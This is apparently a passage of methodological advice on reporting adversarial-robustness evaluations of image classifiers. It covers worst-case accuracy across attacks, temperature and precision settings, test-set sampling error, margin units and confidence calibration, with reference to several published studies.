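The headline figure should use the worst case across all attacks for each image. Separate figures for each loss show whether one attack caused nearly all the misclassifications and which attack a later evaluator could improve. The report should also give the formula for each loss or a reference to the exact code.

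A report should state the three temperatures separately, because the fault in the temperature study probably lies in the switch from 100 to 1. It should also state the numerical precision used in both training and the attack, particularly if either uses 16-bit numbers. Finally, it should give the number of classes, which determines whether DLR is available and the cross-entropy above which the prediction must be wrong.

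The number of test images sets the sampling error. For a true robust accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about one percentage point with 10,000 images, two with 2,500 and three with 1,000. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the CIFAR test images and three attacks to save computation. It discloses both choices and notes that its figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used 1,024 images for each network, which is enough to detect large differences but not a one-point difference.

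Any margin needs a unit, either logits or a distance in a stated norm. A logit margin is easier to interpret when reported beside the network's typical margin on clean images. For an attack with no perturbation limit, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance from the original images to the adversarial examples instead of the success rate.

Confidence should be reported with the temperature used to compute it, and comparing confidence between networks also requires checking their calibration, or how well confidence matches the share of correct answers. Croce and colleagues found that most robust CIFAR-10 networks were underconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 21 percentage points for the robust networks and reached 70 for one by Pang and colleagues, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. Choosing a new temperature for each network greatly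 reduced the difference. An adversarial example with a confidence of 0.6 may therefore be an unusually confident mistake on one network and a typical mistake on another.
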